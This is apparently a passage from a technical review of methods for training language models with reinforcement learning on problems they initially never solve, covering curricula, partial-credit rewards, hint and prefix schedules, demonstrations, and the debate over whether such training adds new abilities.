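Curricula speed up training more reliably than they improve the final model. *Actor-Curator*, which trains a second model to select problems, reports speed-ups of up to 80%, and AdaRFT reached a given accuracy in far fewer steps. Gains in final accuracy are usually a few points and depend on the set-up. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) reports a gain of 2.01 points over uniform sampling when training an adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to a frozen model. Doubling the adapter's rank, which gives it more capacity, cut the gain to 0.48 points, while the score with uniform sampling did not change.

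*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) found that choosing problems with mixed results in advance changed GRPO's test accuracy by no more than one point, and attributes this to GRPO already ignoring groups with uniform results. The share of these groups rose from 26–29% early in training to 61–70% at the end, so the choice of problems affected wasted computation more than what the model learned.

A curriculum also needs some problems the model can solve. If every attempt fails, AdaRFT stays at its easiest problems, and SEC with pass/fail reward samples every category equally because its estimates all fall to zero.

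## Hints, partial credit and demonstrations for tasks never solved

Some tasks have no easier version that the model can solve, or none that a developer knows how to write. The model then needs outside help to succeed for the first time. The grader can give credit for partly correct work, the prompt can contain the beginning of a solution, or the model can train on complete solutions before reinforcement learning starts.

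### Partial credit as a warm-up

Sun and colleagues tested partial credit on the family of Manufactoria puzzles that Qwen3-4B-Instruct never solved in 128 attempts each. The model has to write a program that accepts a tape if a given sequence of colors appears anywhere on it. They trained on 742 of these puzzles, with 48 puzzles per step and 16 attempts at each.

With a pass/fail reward, the model made no progress. The reward was then changed to the fraction of tests each program passed. Wrong programs now earned different scores, so GRPO could rank them. For example, a program that passes six tests out of ten gets a positive advantage if the others pass four. The dense rewards on star graphs had stayed at zero because they still required some attempt to succeed, whereas this reward can be above zero even when no program passes every test.

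The fraction of tests passed rose for about 100 steps and then leveled off, while fewer than 0.01% of programs passed every test. A program can earn much of this reward without solving the puzzle. For example, a program that rejects every tape passes every test in which rejection is the right answer.

Sun and colleagues successfully used partial credit as a warm-up before switching to pass/fail rewards. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test. The rate then climbed steeply, and the final model solved nearly all of 100 new puzzles from the same family.

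The flat stretch differed from a run with no reward. At 768 attempts per step, even a 0.01% success rate would give about 35 successes in 450 steps, and GRPO gives a lone success among 16 attempts a weight of 3.9. A developer who looked only at the average reward could easily have stopped the run. At the reported rate of three days on 16 GPUs for 1,000 steps, the flat stretch alone took about 500 GPU-hours.

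Sun and colleagues call the jump *grokking*, a term that researchers first used for networks that suddenly handle new examples long after memorizing their training data. They describe it as the moment when the model discovers the key strategy. Steady doubling could produce a similar curve. A solve rate that starts at 0.01% is still below 1% after six doublings and passes 80% after 13.

They also tried to shorten the flat stretch. In one version, the procedure stored successful attempts and added up to three of them to the group when the same puzzle came up again. The jump came earlier, but the model then improved more slowly than without the stored attempts. In another version, the procedure also showed the model the tests its program had failed and let it continue writing. The jump again came earlier, but training was less stable, and the model often kept its original wrong program.

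A curriculum of related puzzles could replace the warm-up, but only with the right intermediate puzzles. The model trained on three basic families, then on one of two intermediate families from the same difficulty tier, and finally on the target family. In one intermediate family, the task is to check whether the whole tape fits a pattern, such as red, blue, red repeated. In the other, the task is to read the colors as binary digits and check whether the number reaches a threshold. After the pattern puzzles, the model learned to solve nearly all of the target puzzles, but after the number puzzles its solve rate stayed low. Matching patterns and searching for a sequence require similar programs, so sharing steps with the target puzzles mattered more here than difficulty tier.

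### Where the warm-up and the new skills fell short

The warm-up failed on a harder Manufactoria family, in which the program must put given colors at the start of the tape. Partial credit rose a little and leveled off, and no program passed every test. Because a program can add colors only to the end, it has to add the new ones there and then move the whole original tape behind them, color by color. A model can pass a few tests without getting close to this method, so partial credit probably did little to lead the model to it.

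Sun and colleagues studied transfer on a different set of tasks, the programs that predict where bouncing objects will be. Qwen3-4B-Instruct could already solve a few of these, so they trained it on 6,000 basic problems with a pass/fail reward throughout. Its solve rate jumped to about 70% near step 200. The table shows the trained model's results on new problems.

| New problems | Solve rate after training |
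|---|---|
| Same kinds, same difficulty | 70–85% |
| Same kinds, one level harder | 50–75% |
| Same kinds, two levels harder | 15–50% |
| Same kinds, three levels harder | Below 10% |
| Two trained kinds combined, such as a moving container with gravity | 60–70% |
| Special starting conditions that make the motion repeat exactly | Near zero |

The model had solved almost none of the combined problems before training. Programs are easy to combine because the code for one effect can be placed next to the code for another. The repeating motions require a different idea, which the model did not find.

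### Adding part of a solution to the prompt

Many tasks have no natural partial score. A mathematics grader checks only the final answer, and most wrong answers are no better than others. But collections of mathematics problems often include worked solutions, and a developer can show the model the first part of a solution.

In *GHPO*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) give such hints only when every attempt in a group fails. They had found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed 52% of about 900,000 competition problems. The model first attempts each problem eight times without hints. If all eight attempts fail, they add the first 25% of the reference solution to the prompt, then 50% and finally 75% if the model keeps failing. They give no hints during the first 20 training steps, because a model that has not yet learned the answer format seems to fail everything.

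This method removes a problem's hint when the model solves the problem without it at least once in a group, rather than on a schedule. Later in training, about 60% of the problems in a batch still needed hints, so the model mostly practiced with part of the solution in view.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained with hints averaged 44.2% over six benchmarks when tested without them, compared with 40.9% after ordinary GRPO on the same 18,300 problems. Its score was 0.2 points higher on MATH-500 and 0.7 lower on OlympiadBench, another large set, so the higher average comes from the other four benchmarks, one of which has only 40 problems. These scores don't measure whether the model learned to solve the hinted problems by itself.

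### A hint that can only get shorter

Zhu and Han measured this on new problems of the same kind. They started with the 147 of 2,000 problems that Qwen3-1.7B had failed 64 times. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much stronger model, wrote a step-by-step solution to each. Zhu and Han dropped the 11 problems it got wrong and, of the rest, kept the 128 with the shortest text.

Before training, the small model solved 2.2% of the 147 problems at least once in eight attempts with no hint. This rose to 34.0% with a quarter of the solution in the prompt, 53.6% with half and 85.4% with all of it. The model therefore failed all eight attempts on about one problem in seven even when it had a complete solution to copy.

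The Monotone Frontier Curriculum method keeps a maximum hint length for each problem, starting with the full solution. On each visit, it draws a hint length at random between zero and the maximum. If the hint is shorter than the maximum and at least half of the eight attempts succeed, its length becomes the new maximum. The maximum never increases. Suppose a solution has nine steps and the model reaches this threshold with a four-step hint. The method then draws between zero and four steps, so the model works without a hint on one visit in five instead of one in ten.

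An older method, AdaBack, also gives longer hints after failures. It settled at a level of help that suited the model, and the share of visits without a hint leveled off at about 40%. When the maximum hint length could only decrease, the share reached about 60%. But under that rule, one lucky group of attempts can shorten the hints too early. A model with a 30% solve rate gets at least four successes in eight attempts about 19% of the time.

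The table gives results without hints. The first column of scores covers 22 new problems that the starting model had also failed 64 times. The second is an average over nine tests that include these 22 problems.

| Training of Qwen3-1.7B | 22 new unsolved problems | Average over nine tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 36.8% |
| Supervised training on the 128 solutions | 13.6% | 39.8% |
| Ordinary GRPO on all 2,000 problems | 23.9% | 44.3% |
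| AdaBack on the 128 problems | 29.5% | 45.8% |
| Monotone Frontier Curriculum on the 128 problems | 31.8% | 47.3% |

The model learned to solve problems of this kind unaided, but ordinary GRPO without hints produced most of the same improvement. On the 22 problems, the hint curriculum gave 14 more correct answers out of 176 than GRPO, a difference that could be chance. The hint curriculum also led with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, 23.3% to 16.5%.

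The 22 problems also seem easier than the original 147. After ordinary GRPO, the model succeeded in 24% of single attempts at the 22, but it solved only about 24% of the 147 at least once in eight attempts. The 31.8% is therefore probably too high an estimate for the original problems.

Zhu and Han describe their method as 16 times more data-efficient than GRPO because it uses 128 problems instead of 2,000. Each run used about 1.2 million attempts, which is about 9,600 per problem with 128 problems and 600 per problem with 2,000. The method therefore helps a developer who has few problems, but it doesn't reduce computation.

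### Adjusting the length of a prefix

*Max Out GRPO Signal* supplies the help as the beginning of the model's answer. The model continues from this *prefix*, and the update ignores the prefix tokens. The prefix length acts as a difficulty setting, which a controller adjusts to keep the solve rate near 50%.

Before training, the model attempts a sample of problems with prefixes of several lengths, to find a suitable starting length. Every ten steps, the controller compares the recent solve rate with the target and lengthens or shortens the prefix for the whole collection. Problems that looked hard at the start get a longer prefix than average, and easy ones get a shorter prefix. Over the last fifth of training, a falling cap reduces every prefix to zero, so the model finishes on problems without a prefix.

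The table shows accuracy on 1,000 new problems, without prefixes, for three sizes of Qwen3 model trained on about 6,800 hard mathematics problems.

| Training | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 19.6% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
| Adjusted prefixes | 41.8% | 48.2% | 64.1% |
| Gain in points | 22.2 | 18.1 | 9.2 |

The smallest model gained most, as one would expect if it had the largest share of zero-reward tasks. With prefix length fixed throughout training, the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 36.2%, so adjusting the length accounted for about two-thirds of the gain. The model still reached 44.8% when the prefixes were not withdrawn at the end, so much of what it learned with them carried over to plain problems without special practice.

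Each method had the same training compute budget, but this excluded the attempts used to set the starting point and rate the problems. By the paper's accounting formula, those attempts come to roughly a sixth of the budget if they were of similar length. That is too little to explain gains of this size.

The 1.7-billion-parameter model also got better at problems it had failed 16 times before training. After training, about 17% of its attempts at these problems succeeded, and it solved about 22% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. Because the two figures are close, the model had learned to solve about a fifth of the problems roughly three times in four, and still failed the rest. A problem with a 17% solve rate can still be failed 16 times in a row, so the model may already have been able to solve some of these problems before training. The paper gives no matching figure for ordinary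 GRPO.

### Correcting for the missing hint

Training with hints makes successful steps more probable when the prompt contains a hint, but users will give the model problems without hints. Any benefit carries over to those problems only because the model uses the same parameters for both. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) calls this effect *back-generalization* and relies on it to train on a mixture of plain problems and problems with fixed prefixes.

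Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Context GRPO*, try to remove the mismatch. The model makes its attempts with a hint, but the procedure updates its behavior on the plain prompt and weights each token by

w = P(token | plain prompt) / P(token | hinted prompt)

where both probabilities also depend on the tokens the model has already written. A step that the model would have taken anyway has a weight near 1. A step that it took only because of the hint has a weight near 0.

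For whole responses, the average weight is provably p/q for successes and (1 − p)/(1 − q) for failures, where p is the solve rate without the hint and q is the solve rate with it. If p is 0.1% and q is 50%, the average weight is 0.002 for successes and about 2 for failures. This weighting also provably gives, on average, the same update as training on the plain prompt.

The proof undermines the purpose of the hint. The gradient of the solve rate without the hint is proportional to that rate, p, so an exact estimate is almost zero for a problem the model almost never solves. In practice, the method departs from the exact formula by weighting each token separately. Most tokens in a solution are probably about as likely without the hint as with it, so they keep nearly all of their credit. This separate weighting is likely why the method learns anything from unsolved problems.

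The training set was 595 problems from MATH that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed 64 times. Each problem appeared once without a hint and once with the shortest hint that gave at least one success in eight attempts. The hints stayed the same throughout training. In the table, the first three score columns are for the 595 training problems without hints, and the last three are averages over three other tests. "No correction" is POPE, which uses the same hints without correcting for the mismatch and was the best of the competing methods on the 595 problems.

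| Method | 595 problems: 7 billion | 3 billion | 1.5 billion | Other tests: 7 billion | 3 billion | 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 27.8% | 23.5% | 17.6% |
| Hints, no correction | 6.8% | 6.1% | 2.9% | 30.3% | 24.0% | 17.9% |
| Hints, corrected | 6.2% | 1.3% | 2.5% | 31.7% | 25.2% | 19.4% |

The unaided solve rates on the 595 problems are all low. On the 3-billion-parameter model, the correction removed nearly all of the gain on these problems but gave the best result on the other tests. It would therefore suit a developer who wants a better model overall, but not one who needs a particular task solved.

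Two other uncorrected methods scored 0.1 to 1.2 points below ordinary GRPO on the other tests at the smaller sizes. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that small models handle the mismatch poorly, but the evidence is weak because the gaps are small and each small-model result comes from a single run. Their comparison also favors hints, because GRPO trained only on problems selected for yielding no reward under GRPO.

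In these experiments, adjusting hints during training did not help. The 7-billion-parameter model reached only 2.5% on the 595 problems, less than half its result with fixed hints. This conflicts with *Max Out GRPO Signal*, but that paper used a different controller and a much larger training set that included many partly solvable problems.

### Demonstrations before reinforcement learning

Complete solutions can help most when a model cannot begin a task. Raoof and colleagues found that reinforcement learning barely improved an 8-billion-parameter model on command-line and software tasks until the model had trained on a stronger model's solutions.

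Sorokin, Volovikova and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroHero*, trained models of 5 million to 50 million parameters from random weights, with no pretraining on general text. Such a model writes meaningless text at first, so it would almost never produce a valid action by chance. They collected successful attempts by a much larger model in each environment, trained the small model to predict the larger model's responses, and continued with proximal policy optimization.

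In WebShop, the model searches a store and buys a product that fits a request. In Alfworld-Dialogue, it carries out household tasks from incomplete instructions and can ask about what is missing. With the smallest sets of demonstrations, which contained about 1,200 to 2,200 decisions, the models solved 0.8–3.4% of WebShop tasks and 3.7–9.7% of household tasks, which is around or above the minimum that labs look for in a training task. With the largest sets, the 10-million-parameter model solved 56.8% of WebShop tasks and 67.2% of household tasks.

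Reinforcement learning then improved on the demonstrations in some cases. A 5-million-parameter model solved half of the household validation tasks before this training. Afterward, it solved 74.4% of 134 new tasks, averaged over three runs, compared with 67.9% for the 26-billion-parameter model that had supplied the demonstrations. The gap is about nine tasks, so it could partly be chance. In WebShop, the small model scored 50.0% with reinforcement learning alone and 67.2% when it also kept learning from the expert's text, compared with 70% for the expert.

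These results show that a small amount of supervised training can move a narrow task out of the zero-reward range. Every model began with demonstrations, so the results don't show what reinforcement learning would have done without them.

Demonstrations gave less in mathematics, where the models already had extensive pretraining. In *Max Out GRPO Signal*, training on reference solutions before GRPO raised accuracy from 30.1% to 33.1%, compared with 48.2% from adjusted prefixes. Zhu and Han's supervised training on 128 solutions raised the model's success rate on the 22 unsolved problems from 0.6% to 13.6%. This took about half a GPU-hour, compared with about 720 for each of their reinforcement learning runs. They did not try the two methods in sequence, which is the obvious experiment for a developer with a small budget.

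### Sharpening old skills or adding new ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can give a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. Yang Yue and colleagues argued for the second view in 2025. According to Sun and colleagues and to Zhu and Han, Yue's team found that models trained with pass/fail rewards beat their starting versions when each gets one attempt per problem, but that the starting versions do as well or better when each gets many attempts.

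An invented example shows how this can happen. A starting model solves each of 100 problems 10% of the time. Training raises the solve rate to 90% on 60 of them and lowers it to zero on the other 40. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 54 on average and the starting model 10. With 64 attempts, the starting model solves nearly all 100 and the trained model only 60, because training has narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

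Agrawal and colleagues' results on one set of olympiad problems fit the sharpening view. Their 7-billion-parameter model improved from 19.5% to 24.3% on single attempts, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts went from 44.8% to 44.3%. Yang, Zang and colleagues' experiments on factual questions also fit this view, since training mostly made stored facts easier to retrieve.

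By contrast, the 2025 paper *ProRL* reported that much longer training expanded what a model could solve, most clearly on puzzles the starting model did badly on. Sun and colleagues accept this result but note that ProRL's training data mixed many kinds of task, which makes it hard to tell where a new ability came from. Their Manufactoria experiment uses one kind of puzzle in a programming language they invented, so the model could not have seen the solutions before. Near-complete success on these puzzles is therefore harder to explain as sharpening.

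No number of attempts can strictly settle the question, because a language model gives every possible response some probability. A correct program was therefore already possible in principle. The 12,800 failures before training show only that the starting model would have needed more than about 4,000 attempts per success on average. For a developer, an ability that rare is effectively absent. But the starting model's failed programs contained part of the method. The program that rejected a tape at the first wrong color, for example, already tracked how much of the sequence it had matched. Training added the missing step of returning to an earlier point after a mismatch, so one could reasonably call the result a new skill or a repaired old one.

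Outside help also changes what comparing a model before and after training can show. Yue and colleagues' claim is about training with pass/fail rewards alone, and the Manufactoria model learned nothing from those until it had been trained with partial credit. Zhu and Han gave their starting and trained models up to 256 attempts at each of 90 competition problems. The 1.7-billion-parameter starting model solved 57.8% at least once, the model trained with ordinary GRPO 60.0%, and the one trained with the hint curriculum 70.0%. Ordinary GRPO added only two problems, which is close to what Yue and colleagues would predict. The larger gain came from training that included a stronger model's solutions, so it shows that a small model can learn from outside information through reinforcement learning, but it is little evidence of what the model could have found by itself.
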